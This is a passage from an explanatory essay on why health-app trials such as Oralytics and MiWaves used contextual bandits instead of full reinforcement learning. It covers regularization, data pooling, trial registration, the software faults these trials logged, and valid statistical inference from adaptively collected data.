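Health apps are much noisier than these test problems, however. In the tests, the average rewards of the two actions typically differed by over three times the standard deviation of the noise. For a prompt in a health app, the difference is perhaps a tenth of the standard deviation. Delayed effects were also large in the tests, because each action had its own random set of next states. A message probably changes a person's state only slightly, which makes planning ahead less useful and harder to learn. The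 best horizon for an app may therefore be shorter than in the tests, but the tests can't show whether it is as short as one decision.

### A bandit as a fixed belief about tomorrow

Lowering the discount factor can act as regularization, which pulls estimates toward something simpler to prevent overfitting. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024), Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues proved that planning with a lower discount factor produces the same policy as keeping the true one and blending the estimated transition probabilities with a fixed distribution that is the same for every state and action. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already covered the case where this distribution is uniform, making every next state equally likely.

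Suppose a person is either receptive or worn out. From the data, the designer estimates an 80% chance that she will be receptive tomorrow if the app sends nothing tonight, and a 60% chance if it sends a message. The true discount factor is 0.9, but the designer plans with 0.45, so the weight on the fixed distribution is 1 − 0.45/0.9, or one half. Averaging each estimate with a uniform 50% gives 65% and 55%, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 10.

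Let V be the extra value of being receptive tomorrow. With the lower discount factor, the message reduces discounted future value by 0.45 × 0.20 × V, or 0.09V. With the true discount factor and the blended probabilities, the reduction is 0.9 × 0.10 × V, which is also 0.09V. Blending also adds the same constant to the value of every action, so it can't change which action is best.

At a planning discount factor of 0, the fixed distribution replaces the estimates and the gap disappears. A bandit therefore behaves like a full learner whose model assumes that messages don't affect tomorrow's state. In Bayesian terms, this assumption is a prior, a belief held before seeing the data. Rathnam and colleagues note that at 0 the prior is infinitely strong, which means no amount of evidence about delayed effects can overturn it.

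Lower discount factors above 0 also have the odd property of regularizing most heavily where data are most plentiful and regularization is least needed. A prior's strength can be measured by the number of imaginary observations it adds to the real ones. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45 adds 10 imaginary observations for an action that the data contain 10 times in some state, and 1,000 for one that they contain 1,000 times. An ordinary prior adds the same number in both cases, so real data eventually outweigh it.

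In simulations on three small standard problems, a uniform prior did as well as or better than a lower discount factor. The two performed similarly in a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumors. In one of the small problems, a swimmer must move against a current to reach the larger reward. There, a prior that one action moves left and the other right did even better. So scarce data justify strong assumptions, but a designer doesn't have to choose the ones a bandit makes. A full learner could start with a strong prior that messages barely affect tomorrow's state and update it as data arrive. With as little data as Oralytics had, though, it might make nearly the same decisions as a bandit, and the team would have a second model to specify and maintain.

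How well a lower discount factor works also depends on the data. In tests reported in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when states changed slowly, which makes a small sample less representative of the full range of states. Health apps probably meet only the second condition. Habits change slowly, but people spend most days in a few familiar states, and a learning algorithm sends more messages in some states than in others.

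### Pooling people's data

Designers can also reduce variance by pooling, or learning one model from many people's data. Without pooling, an Oralytics participant's algorithm would have learned only from her own 140 decisions, and would have had the most data about her on day 70, just before she left. With full pooling, a shared algorithm could learn from everyone who had enrolled so far. The trial recruited about five people every two weeks, so later participants benefited most.

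The drawback of pooling is another bias. Gazi and colleagues note that it pulls decisions toward what suits the average person. Partial pooling is a compromise in which the algorithm keeps separate estimates for each person but draws them toward the group's, most strongly when it has little data about that person.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2025), checked their choice of full pooling after the trial. They fitted a model to each of the 72 participants with usable data, then simulated the trial 500 times with full pooling and 500 times with no pooling. They measured brushing quality as seconds of brushing minus seconds of pressing too hard, capped at 180. The average was 69.72 seconds with full pooling and 69.38 with no pooling.

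The gap of about a third of a second is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the simulation. But it is only 0.5% of the average, too small to matter for dental health. Among people with poorer brushing, measured at the 25th percentile, the two methods were practically equal, at 43.05 and 43.02 seconds. The result supports the conclusion that pooling did no harm on average and helped very slightly, which is weaker than Trella and colleagues' conclusion that it had been worth it. The comparison also did not directly test planning ahead, because both versions were bandits.

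The team also tested whether what the algorithm had learned could be due to chance. For each of 16 states, they simulated the trial repeatedly with messages that had no effect in that state, and compared the results with the algorithm's estimates from the actual trial. The algorithm had correctly learned to favor evening messages for people who had brushed poorly, received few messages and not opened the app the day before. It had also correctly learned that morning messages were ineffective for engaged people who already brushed well. But in a third state, the morning after poor brushing and several messages, its growing confidence that messages helped was probably due to chance, even though it was a bandit that used pooled data and had only five numbers to learn about the effect of a message.

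A full learner can pool data too, which makes its problem manageable in size, but the effects it has to find are still small. In the simplified patient model with 16 situations, 10,080 decisions spread evenly would give 315 observations of each action in each situation. If the estimated chance of moving to a particular situation were 1 in 16, its standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. The algorithm could hardly distinguish a message that changed that chance by 2 points from one that had no effect.

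### The objection from worst-case theory

Some theorists dispute that a longer horizon requires much more data. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an algorithm needs must grow in proportion to the horizon, where an episode is one complete run of decisions, such as one patient's 70 days. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved the conjecture with an algorithm for which this number grows only with a power of the horizon's logarithm, though the algorithm was too slow to be practical.

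Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then found an efficient algorithm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret over K episodes is at most

√(SAK) + S²A

where S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. No bandit algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(SAK), even when every episode is a single decision. With enough episodes the S²A becomes negligible, so in the worst case a long horizon costs almost nothing extra.

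"Enough" means about S³A episodes. For 16 states and two actions, that is 8,192 patients, over a hundred times as many as Oralytics had. With Oralytics's 72 patients, the theorem bounds regret at about 48 + 512 = 560. But the theorem scales rewards so that each patient's total is at most 1, so even the worst possible algorithm's regret can't exceed 72, and the bound guarantees nothing for a trial of this size.

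The theorem also assumes that the algorithm observes the complete state, and that people respond on day 70 exactly as they would have in the same state on day 1. If responses change over the course, the √(SAK) part grows by a factor of the square root of the horizon, which is about 12 for 140 decisions. The theorem is compatible with the figure of 44,000 decisions because it measures accuracy as a share of the patient's total reward, and an effect of a fixed number of seconds becomes a smaller share as the course gets longer.

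Both results are mathematical, and neither comes from a deployment. They show that, contrary to a common assumption, a long horizon does not by itself mean that learning needs a lot of data. That need comes from having many states, observing them incompletely and looking for small effects. Gazi and colleagues add that worst-case guarantees are often too conservative for real settings, so an algorithm might do better with 72 patients than the theorem guarantees.

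### Borrowing information from elsewhere

A trial doesn't have to supply all the information. Designers can use earlier data to set a bandit's priors, as they did for Oralytics. This assumes that the earlier participants resemble the new ones and that the earlier study tried the same actions. Participants can differ even between studies of the same app. HeartSteps, a walking app, was used first with sedentary adults in the Midwest, then with adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and later with adults with obesity in the Southwest. The Oralytics team had two earlier data sets, from 32 and 13 people. Neither study had sent any messages, so the data showed how people brush without prompts but not how they respond to a prompt, let alone to the fifth in a week. The first Oralytics trial has since produced data with messages, which the team planned to use to redesign the algorithm for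 a second phase.

Simulators could supply unlimited practice, as they did for Gran Turismo, but only if they respond as people would. Designers often lack a model of how people respond to prompts, as Trella and colleagues note in their 2022 guidelines. The Oralytics team built simulators, but used them to compare candidate algorithms before the trial. No data on messages existed, so experts supplied a range of plausible effects. An algorithm trained to plan ahead in such a simulator would learn the delayed effects its designers had built in.

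Designers could reduce how much an algorithm has to learn by drawing a diagram of which variables affect which and having it estimate only those links. In the simplified patient model, a full reinforcement learning algorithm has to estimate 480 free transition probabilities. If the four yes-or-no facts change independently of one another given the current situation and action, the number falls to 128. If each fact depends only on its own previous value and the action, it falls to 16, half the number of average rewards that the bandit has to learn. But if the diagram omits a real link, it causes a bias that more data won't remove, as the bandit does by ignoring the effect of actions on later situations. Gazi and colleagues drew such a diagram for the fifth deployment of HeartSteps, but they knew of no deployed online algorithm that explicitly used one to learn faster.

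Language models are the newest candidate for making up for the shortage of data. One could read a participant's note that her leg is sore and block a walking suggestion, while an algorithm with only sensor data might take weeks to learn to withhold it. A language model could also choose the actions itself, using its general knowledge of how people tire of reminders. But that knowledge may not apply to these particular people and messages, and checking the model's predictions of delayed effects would require the same scarce data. Gazi and colleagues found language-model tutors, a therapy chatbot and a health coach in use with real people, but all of them hold open-ended conversations. As of their 2026 survey, no study had let a language model choose repeatedly from a fixed set of interventions for real people and adapt to the results as they came in.

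## Algorithms that must run unattended and unchanged

Even a team with enough data to learn delayed effects would have to finish designing its algorithm before the trial began. Researchers register a clinical trial in advance by publishing what they will do to participants and how they will judge the result. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded Oralytics, requires this of the trials it pays for. Trella and colleagues explain that the requirement covers every part of the intervention, including any algorithm that learns during the trial.

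A registered algorithm can still change its decisions as data arrive, but the researchers fix how it does so: the state, the reward, the statistical model, the starting distribution and the timing of updates. If they rewrote the reward halfway through a trial because they noticed too many evening messages, early and late participants would receive different interventions. Other scientists couldn't tell which one the trial had tested or how to replicate it. In their 2022 design guidelines, Trella and colleagues call such decisions about the algorithm's design a "one-way door". The LowSalt4Life 2 trial had the same constraint.

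Oralytics shows how a trial can lock in a debatable choice. Nine people had used the app for 35 days in a pilot study that sent messages. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team fitted a model to each person's data to build the algorithm's starting distribution. On average, the fitted models implied that a morning message reduced brushing by 57 seconds if the person had not opened the app the day before, and by about 5 seconds if they had.

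The team believed that a message could not reduce the brushing that came right after it, so they replaced the 57-second loss with zero but kept the 53 seconds. The algorithm's starting estimate was therefore that a message would add 53 seconds for anyone who had just used the app, although the pilot fits implied almost no effect. Nine people are too few to show which figure was more accurate, and the team made the starting distribution wide enough for new data to correct it. Still, the algorithm relied on that distribution alone until the first update after the fifteenth participant had started, which the team expected to take about five weeks.

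The constraint applies only to the algorithm, and engineers repaired the software around it several times during the trial. The constraint also ends with the trial, so a second phase can use a new design. A company can revise its app at any time, so this argument for bandits is strongest in registered trials.

### Three meanings of stability

Designers want an unattended algorithm to be stable, but the word has three meanings:

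- **The software keeps running.** Data arrive, calculations finish and messages go out without constant human attention.
- **Performance holds up across plausible environments.** The algorithm does reasonably well whether people tire of messages quickly or slowly, for example.
- **The policy settles down as data accumulate.** If researchers repeated the trial, the algorithm would end up with about the same policy. This matters mainly for analyzing the data afterwards.

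An algorithm can be stable in the sense that its server runs without faults for ten months, yet still send useless messages.

The first two meanings come from the 2022 guidelines, in which Trella and colleagues adapted a framework the statistician Bin Yu developed to judge prediction algorithms by their predictability, computability and stability. Because an algorithm that sends messages must choose good actions as well as predict well, they replaced predictability with *personalization*, meaning how well the algorithm maximizes each user's rewards. They measure it by the average reward across all users, the average for a user at the 25th percentile, and how quickly rewards rise during the trial.

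*Computability* is whether the algorithm can work within the trial's limits on time, money and data. For example, the team wanted the evening decision to take account of that morning's brushing, but the planned system would receive those data only if the user opened the app between the two sessions, and few people would. When money or time is short, the guidelines favor a simpler algorithm because it is easier to build, test and monitor, and this is the framework's most direct argument for a bandit.

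The team simulated trials before the real one to test the algorithm's stability across environments. For the final design, it built 12 environments from the brushing records of 31 people in an earlier study. These combined two effect sizes, three rates at which people's response to messages faded, and brushing habits that either drifted over time or did not. In all 12, one model pooled across all participants gave better average brushing than separate models. But every candidate was a contextual bandit, because the team had already ruled out full reinforcement learning. The tests therefore can't show how full reinforcement learning would have performed when responses faded.

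### A day and a week of Oralytics

The trial of 79 people ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Its software had three main parts: an app on the participant's phone, a learning service that ran the bandit, and a main controller that passed data between them. Trella and colleagues describe the daily routine, which began at around 4 a.m. Pacific time:

1. The learning service asked the controller for a list of current participants and their latest brushing and app data.
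2. It matched each new reward to the state and action that had preceded it. The previous evening's brushing had to wait a day, because the period for recording it did not close until the next morning's decision point.
3. It worked out each participant's current state.
4. It calculated the probability of sending each message, drew the decisions at random and sent the controller a schedule.
5. The phone collected the new schedule when the participant opened the app.

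Every Sunday at 4:04 a.m., the service also updated its model of how people respond, using all the data so far. It then used the new model to make decisions for everyone until the following Sunday.

The last step of the daily routine failed when a participant didn't open the app. If she opened it on Monday and not again until Saturday, the decisions the service made for her from Tuesday to Friday never reached her phone. The service therefore gave each participant a schedule for the rest of her 70 days. It chose the first day's two actions from her actual state. For the next 13 days, it used her most recent brushing average and assumed she had not opened the app. After that, each message had a 50% chance of going out. Staff texted anyone who had not opened the app for five days, and called if they still had not opened it after another five.

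In simulations by Trella and colleagues, average brushing under the design they deployed differed by at most 0.21 seconds between weekly and daily updates in any of the 12 environments. They suggest that the delays caused by unopened apps may be one reason, because a better policy doesn't help until its decisions reach the phone. They chose weekly updates, which also made the later statistical analysis less computationally demanding.

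### What went wrong in Oralytics

The team specified three fallback methods before the trial:

- If a new schedule did not reach the phone, the app used the last one it had received.
- If the service could not build a schedule properly, it gave every message a 50% chance.
- If data were missing or malformed, the service stored the record but left it out of the model update.

The trial needed all three. The table lists the faults that Trella and colleagues recorded in the learning service.

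| Date | Fault | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Service could not read its database | 1 | 50% chance for each message |
| November 16 and 17, 2023 | Service went down | 23 each day | Last schedule on the phone |
| November 17, 2023 | Service could not read its database | 1 | 50% chance for each message |
| November 25 to 30 and December 15 and 16, 2023 | Service could not get app data | 1 each day | Record left out of the update |
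| January 24 and 25, 2024 | Service went down | 24 each day | Last schedule on the phone |
| February 21, 2024 | Service could not read its database | 5 | 50% chance for each message |

The two outages probably affected everyone in the trial at the time, which would have been about 25 people, since about five joined every two weeks and each stayed for ten weeks. Those who had opened the app the day before an outage still received messages based on recent data. Neither outage fell on a Sunday, so neither interrupted a weekly update. The faults in the table add up to 109 person-days, about 2% of the 5,530 person-days that 79 people would spend in a 70-day trial.

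Two other faults did more damage than those figures suggest. Early in the trial, staff noticed on a dashboard that very few participants had any messages scheduled. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) traced this to the main controller, which had sent blank schedules to some phones because it had not waited long enough to receive everyone's schedule. The learning service was working properly. The fallbacks did not help because the blank schedules reached the phones as if they were valid. Engineers fixed the problem the next business day.

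The other fault caused the software to save seven participants' data incorrectly. This left usable data from only 72 of the 79, a loss of 9% in a trial that already had little data. A fallback that supplies a reasonable message when the software fails can't recover data that was stored incorrectly.

As more people joined the trial, the learning service began to exceed the controller's limit on requests per minute. The controller then returned empty responses, which the service could not interpret. An automatic email alerted the engineers, who found a more efficient way to request the data. A short pilot with nine people would probably not have revealed this fault.

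The team ranked possible faults by severity. Red faults harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, yellow faults impair the algorithm's ability to learn or choose actions, and green faults need only documentation for later analysis. The red checks looked for participants who had received far too many or too few messages and for probabilities outside the permitted range. Trella and colleagues report in their 2026 monitoring paper that these checks never found a problem in Oralytics or in MiWaves, the trial for young cannabis users. But the checks covered what the algorithm assigned, not what the phone delivered, so they could not be relied on to catch blank schedules.

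### Actions meant for someone else

MiWaves ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants, each of whom used the app for 30 days. Its team had learned from Oralytics and had more time to prepare, so it wrote more detailed checks. MiWaves could report which part of a request was invalid, whereas Oralytics might report only that communication with the controller had failed. These checks took more work at the start but made faults quicker to fix.

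Its oddest fault occurred on the first day. The team had recruited participants through social media, and staff removed some after finding that they were fraudulent. Nobody had set up the software to report removals to the learning algorithm, which continued to count those people as active. Its list of participants no longer matched the controller's, so some people received actions chosen for others. Within a day, engineers added a check on who was active and restarted the algorithm.

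The mistake did little direct harm, but a similar one in a system that adjusted drug doses could have injured someone. A better learning algorithm would not have prevented it, because the algorithm's choices were sensible given its incorrect information about who would receive them.

MiWaves also ran out of memory in two incidents, in which the controller malfunctioned and the algorithm and database crashed. One crash interrupted the algorithm's daily update. Because the software had not marked that update as complete, the algorithm restarted with its previous model and updated successfully the next day. The engineers added memory and an automatic warning, which went off once more before the trial ended. MiWaves had no long schedule stored on the phone, so when the algorithm could not choose an action, the controller sent a message with 50% probability.

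### What simplicity bought

The documented faults all came from servers, databases, memory limits and messages between programs, not from the bandit's own calculations. A full reinforcement learning algorithm in the same system would have been exposed to the same faults, so they are stronger evidence of the need for good monitoring than of the need for a bandit. The lack of calculation faults is what we would expect if simple calculations are reliable, but without a comparable trial of a full reinforcement learning algorithm, we cannot tell how much the simplicity helped.

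One identifiable benefit is that the Oralytics model has a closed-form update, meaning that a fixed formula gives the exact answer. For a single effect, the formula combines the earlier belief with the new data according to how precise each one is:

new variance = 1 / (1/prior variance + 1/data variance)

new estimate = new variance × (prior estimate/prior variance + data estimate/data variance)

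Suppose the algorithm starts with an estimated effect of 0 seconds and a standard deviation of 17, and the data indicate 5 seconds with a standard error of 4. The updated estimate is 4.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.9. Oralytics did the same calculation with matrices for 15 coefficients at once. Nobody has to decide when to stop the calculation or check whether it finished properly, and the same data always give the same result.

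The team had considered a more complicated bandit that used a "zero-inflated" model. People often skip brushing, so the data contain many zeros, and this model handles them by modeling whether someone brushes separately from how long they brush. But its update has no exact formula, and the approximation takes more computing and is less numerically stable. Trella and colleagues compared the two models in four simulated environments. With data pooled across all users, the simpler model produced about half a second more brushing on average, a difference smaller than its standard error. With a separate model for each user, the zero-inflated model produced about 3 to 4 seconds more.

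The team suggests that the zero-inflated model performed worse because it has more parameters and so needs more data. That explanation fits the results poorly, since this model had its clearest advantage when each algorithm learned from only one person. The team chose the simpler model because it was easier to compute, and with full pooling this choice did not measurably reduce performance.

A second benefit is that the model separates a message's effect from the baseline, which is how well the person would brush without a message. If the team models the baseline incorrectly, the estimate of the message's effect remains unbiased, which is valuable when nobody can correct the model midway. This protection would be harder to keep with a full reinforcement learner. To value a delayed effect, it has to estimate how well the person will brush in tomorrow's state, so errors in the baseline would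 affect its choice tonight.

The fallbacks depend less on the algorithm being a bandit. A 50% chance of sending a message is a usable default because both actions are acceptable, and a full reinforcement learning algorithm could use the same default. Neither algorithm could safely use it for a drug with dangerous side effects. The bandit is at a disadvantage in producing the long schedule, because it has no model of how participants' states change and its designers had to guess future states. A full reinforcement learning algorithm with such a model could forecast them, though with so little data its forecasts might be no better than the designers' guesses.

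### What a full learner would add to the list

A full reinforcement learning algorithm needs a valid next state for each record, in addition to the state, action and reward that a bandit uses. If one day's state is missing, a bandit loses that day's record, but a full algorithm can also lose the previous day's record because its next state is missing. A mix-up like the one in MiWaves could also combine one person's action with another person's next state, causing the algorithm to learn false transitions.

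Planning can magnify errors too. If an algorithm's reward estimates are off by up to 1 second, its estimate of a long-run total can be off by up to 1/(1 − γ) seconds, where γ is the discount factor. That is 10 seconds at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 143 seconds at 0.993, which is high enough to plan over the whole Oralytics course. Errors that affect both actions equally cancel out when the algorithm compares the actions, but other errors can change its choice.

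The designers must also fix more settings in advance, such as the discount factor and the length of a time step. A ten-step horizon covers 40 hours with four-hour steps but only 10 hours with one-hour steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) is devoted to the choice of step length in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Sepsis research also provides the best documented evidence of fragility. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained a full reinforcement learning algorithm to recommend treatments for stabilizing patients' circulation. They varied the input features, neural network design, time step length, reward and random seed, which sets the starting point for the random numbers used in training. These changes could significantly alter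 the learned policy. Sensitivity to the seed is the most worrying, because the seed carries no medical information.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a related problem with a sepsis algorithm, whose results made less clinical sense when it was trained for too long on the same data. The researchers had no obvious score for deciding when to stop, so they used medical judgment and kept the results from after two passes through the data. Researchers can do this when they train an algorithm once on old hospital records. In a registered trial whose algorithm updates every Sunday, they would have to write a stopping rule in advance and trust it for ten months. Trella and colleagues point out that a team can fully validate an algorithm that learns during a trial only after the trial has ended.

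But these sepsis systems used deep neural networks, and much of their fragility may come from the networks rather than from planning ahead. A full reinforcement learner for an app could be far simpler. If it has only 16 states and two actions, a computer can solve the Bellman equation almost instantly, to any accuracy the designers want and without a random seed. The estimates that go into the equation would still be noisy, but the calculation would be about as dependable as the bandit's. The need to run unattended is therefore a strong argument against deep reinforcement learning in a small trial, but a much weaker one against a small, explicit model of how people's states change.

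Public fault logs like the one from Oralytics are hard to find for full reinforcement learning in health trials, so the size of the extra risk remains uncertain. A team could measure part of it by running a full learner alongside a deployed bandit and recording the learner's decisions without sending them to participants. The team would see crashes, failed updates and implausible probabilities under real operating conditions, but not how people would have responded to the learner's choices.

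## Drawing valid conclusions from the data afterwards

Investigators run trials of apps like Oralytics to decide whether to offer them more widely and how to improve them. They can't answer either question from the algorithm's estimates, because the estimates come from a deliberately simplified model and cover only the reward. In a trial that rewarded steps, for example, the investigators might also want to know how the messages affected people's heart rates. Gazi and colleagues treat the analysis between deployments as a separate stage, because the data from each deployment have to inform the design of the next.

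*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) explains that MiWaves was a one-arm trial, so everyone received the app. With no control group, its investigators had to measure the messages' effect by comparing times when the algorithm sent one with times when it didn't. For the next phase of Oralytics, the team planned to randomly assign people to usual dental care with or without the app. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the analysts still need a correct margin of error for the group whose messages the algorithm chose.

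Any algorithm that learns during a trial complicates the analysis of the data. One argument for bandits is that a simple algorithm leaves data that are easier to analyze, but the difficulty depends largely on how the algorithm randomizes.

### Why ordinary methods fail

Ordinary statistical methods assume that earlier results did not influence who got which treatment, but a learning algorithm uses those results to choose treatments. Suppose a message works half the time. An app tries it once, stops if it fails, and tries it once more if it works. Half of all such apps will record a success rate of 0%, a quarter will record 50% and a quarter 100%. The average is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. It is too low because apps that start with a failure never collect the data that could have corrected their estimate, while apps that start with a success collect more.

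Pooling causes another problem. If one Oralytics participant responds unusually well to messages, the shared algorithm sends more of them to everyone else. The usual formulas for a margin of error treat participants as independent, so they count 72 people as 72 separate pieces of evidence. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, proved that the standard formula can then understate the uncertainty. Their correction gives each participant two ways to influence the result:

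participant's influence = direct effect of her own data + effect of her data on the treatments that everyone received later

The standard formula includes only the direct effect.

The correction works under three main conditions. The algorithm's policy must approach a fixed one as more people take part, every action must keep some minimum probability of being chosen, and these probabilities must change smoothly as the algorithm's estimates change. The algorithm's model of people does not have to be correct, and messages can affect how people respond later, so a bandit that wrongly ignores delayed effects can still produce data that support valid conclusions.

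### Limits on the probability of sending

Oralytics and MiWaves both kept the probability of sending a message between 0.2 and 0.8. *reBandit* (2024), which describes the MiWaves algorithm, explains that these limits make it easier to analyze the data after the study and to use the data to evaluate other policies. Trella and colleagues chose the limits for Oralytics to leave enough statistical power. They had used 0.1 and 0.9 in earlier simulations.

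The limits help because a comparison needs plenty of decisions of both kinds. If p is the probability of sending, the standard formula for detecting an effect of d standard deviations becomes:

total decisions = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (d² × p × (1 − p))

The table applies it to an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The last column shows how much brushing time is lost by randomizing if every message adds 5 seconds of brushing, in which case always sending would be best.

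| Probability of sending | Decisions needed | Brushing lost per session |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,140 | 2.5 seconds |
| 80% | 4,900 | 1 second |
| 90% | 8,700 | 0.5 seconds |
| 98% | 40,000 | 0.1 seconds |

If the probability of sending a message is capped at 80%, the 10,080 decisions in the usable Oralytics data are enough to draw valid conclusions. With a 98% cap they are far too few, and participants would have brushed less than a second longer per session. The cap also lets an algorithm detect changes during a study. For example, an algorithm that still withholds a fifth of messages can detect whether people tire of them halfway through.

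### A smooth rule in place of all-or-nothing

Limiting the probability of sending a message doesn't by itself make an algorithm's behavior repeatable. Suppose a message has no effect. Ordinary Thompson sampling sends it with 84% probability if the estimated effect is, by chance, one standard error above zero, and with 16% probability if it is one standard error below. More data shrink the standard error, but the estimate still typically lands about one standard error from zero, so the algorithm can behave in opposite ways in two large trials of the same message. Limiting the probability to between 20% and 80% would only change the 84% to 80% and the 16% to 20%.

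Thompson sampling behaves this way because it treats each possible effect as all or nothing: any positive effect counts fully in favor of sending, and any other effect counts for nothing. Both trials replaced this with a smooth curve. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the formula for MiWaves, where the reward is a score from 0 to 3:

chance of sending = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5 × exp(−21.053 × effect))

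An effect of zero gives a 30% probability of sending the message, an effect of 0.1 points gives 57%, and an effect of 0.2 points gives 76%. The algorithm averages these probabilities over all the effects that are plausible given its data. As data accumulate on a useless message, the plausible effects narrow towards zero, and the probability approaches 30% in every repetition of the trial. Statisticians say that the probabilities *concentrate*. A probability below 50% is sensible here because even a useless message interrupts someone.

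The curve reduces the reward somewhat when an effect is real but small. Even if the algorithm were certain that a message adds 0.1 points, it would send the message only 57% of the time, while ordinary Thompson sampling with the same limits would send it 80% of the time.

### Importance weighting

Investigators often want to know how a rule that nobody used would have performed, such as always sending a message in the evening. The basic tool for this is importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded outcome by a weight:

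weight = probability of the recorded action under the new rule / probability of that action under the algorithm

Suppose the data cover 200 evenings. On 100 of them the person had been brushing poorly, and the algorithm sent a message with 80% probability. On the other 100 she had been brushing well, and it sent one with 20% probability. She brushed for 60 seconds on average after the 80 messages that followed poor brushing, and for 100 seconds after the 20 that followed good brushing. A plain average over the evenings with a message is 68 seconds, which is too low because 80 of those 100 evenings followed poor brushing.

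Under the new rule, the probability of a message is always 1. Each message after poor brushing therefore gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each message after good brushing gets 1/0.2, or 5. Evenings without a message get a weight of 0. The weighted total is 80 × 1.25 × 60 + 20 × 5 × 100, which is 16,000 seconds. Dividing by the 200 evenings gives 80 seconds, the right answer if people always get a message.

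The method depends on an accurate record of the probabilities. This is another reason the fallbacks in Oralytics and MiWaves send messages with a known 50% probability. Analysts can still use these decisions, even though the algorithm didn't make them.

If the new rule covers several decisions in a row, the analyst multiplies their weights, and matching data quickly become scarce as the number of decisions grows. For example, a one-week plan to send a message every evening and none in the morning fixes 14 decisions. If the algorithm chose every action with probability 0.5, only one sequence in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, would match the plan. The usable Oralytics data contain only 720 separate 14-decision windows, so the chance of even one match is about 4%. If one did match, it would get a weight of 16,384 and determine the entire estimate. A rule for a single decision, by contrast, would match about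 half of the 10,080 decisions, each with a weight of 2.

More or fewer windows can match when the probabilities differ from 0.5. If the algorithm chose the plan's action with 80% probability each time, about one window in 23 would match, or about 31 of the 720. If it chose the opposite action with 80% probability each time, only one window in six billion would match. A trial can therefore evaluate a long plan this way only if the plan resembles what the algorithm was already doing.

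Evaluating a plan that spans many decisions is hard whichever algorithm collected the data, so this difficulty is a weaker argument for bandits than it seems. Bandit data are no better for evaluating a week-long plan, and data from full reinforcement learning could be just as good for evaluating a single decision. Bandits do have the advantage of choosing messages for their immediate effects, which designers can check against the data more easily than the effects over many decisions that full reinforcement learning relies on. Designers can avoid the enormous weights involved in evaluating these longer-term effects by modeling how people's states change, but the check then depends on the model's accuracy.

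A middle course is to estimate *excursion effects*, which Zhang, Janson and Murphy discuss. These compare sending a message now with not sending it, while the earlier decisions follow the trial's usual policy. An analyst could extend the comparison to brushing over the following week and leave the later decisions to the algorithm as well. This requires a weight for only one decision, so the analyst can use almost all of the data. But it measures only the delayed effect of one extra message, not how a whole new plan would perform. A week's total brushing score is also noisy, so small effects on it would remain hard to detect.

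### Bandits that never settle

Bandits can themselves produce data that are very hard to interpret. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the algorithm makes two decisions about each person. A message has no effect the first time and lowers the reward by 0.25 the second time, as might happen when people lose interest. The algorithm wrongly assumes that the effect stays the same.

Suppose the algorithm gives everyone an even chance of getting a first message that has no effect, then pools the results. It sends the second message with 95% probability if the people who got the first one did better, and with 5% probability if they did worse. Luck alone decides which group did better, so the average reward per decision will be about −0.12 in half of all trials and about −0.01 in the other half. Adding people doesn't help, because the difference between the groups shrinks but luck still decides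 its direction. Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 trials of 100,000 people each, and the results still varied from trial to trial, both with this kind of rule and with Thompson sampling.

The algorithm can fail in the same way when people's responses are stable but the model has the wrong shape. In another example, a treatment helps people at both ends of a scale and harms those in the middle. The algorithm fits a straight line, and the best fit to this pattern is flat at zero. Random variation tilts the fitted line one way or the other, and the algorithm uses that tilt to choose whom to treat next, which affects the final analysis. Increasing the number of people from 100,000 to a million hardly reduced the variation between trials.

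A smooth rule fixes this but earns less reward. Zhang and colleagues simulated trials with 50 decisions per person, in which recent messages changed how people responded to later ones. With 1,000 people, a smooth rule earned an average reward of 0.213, and 95.5% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. A rule that nearly always took the action that looked best earned 0.46, but only 23.1% of its intervals, computed in the standard way, contained the true value. An even coin flip earned 0.049, so the smooth rule gave up about 60% of the other rule's improvement over the coin flip. With 100 people, 61.1% of the other rule's intervals had contained the true value. That share fell with more people because the intervals narrowed faster than the results became consistent.

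In their simulation of Oralytics, however, the two rules hardly differed. Average brushing quality was 93.96 with the smooth rule and 94.1 with the other, and about 95% of the intervals contained the true value under both. Smoothness might therefore reduce reward a great deal or hardly at all, and the intervals might be badly wrong or fine without it. Designers seldom know beforehand which will happen. PEARL, the large step-count trial, mixed the best-looking action with random ones, which is not a smooth rule, and its team cautioned readers about its confidence intervals.

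The mathematical guarantees for smooth rules apply to trials with very many people. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on consistent estimates, for example, requires the number of people to be large relative to the rarity of the least likely sequence of actions. With a lower limit of 0.2 on each action's probability and 140 decisions, that sequence could have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁸. For a trial with 72 usable participants, the simulations are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

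### What the 2026 papers add

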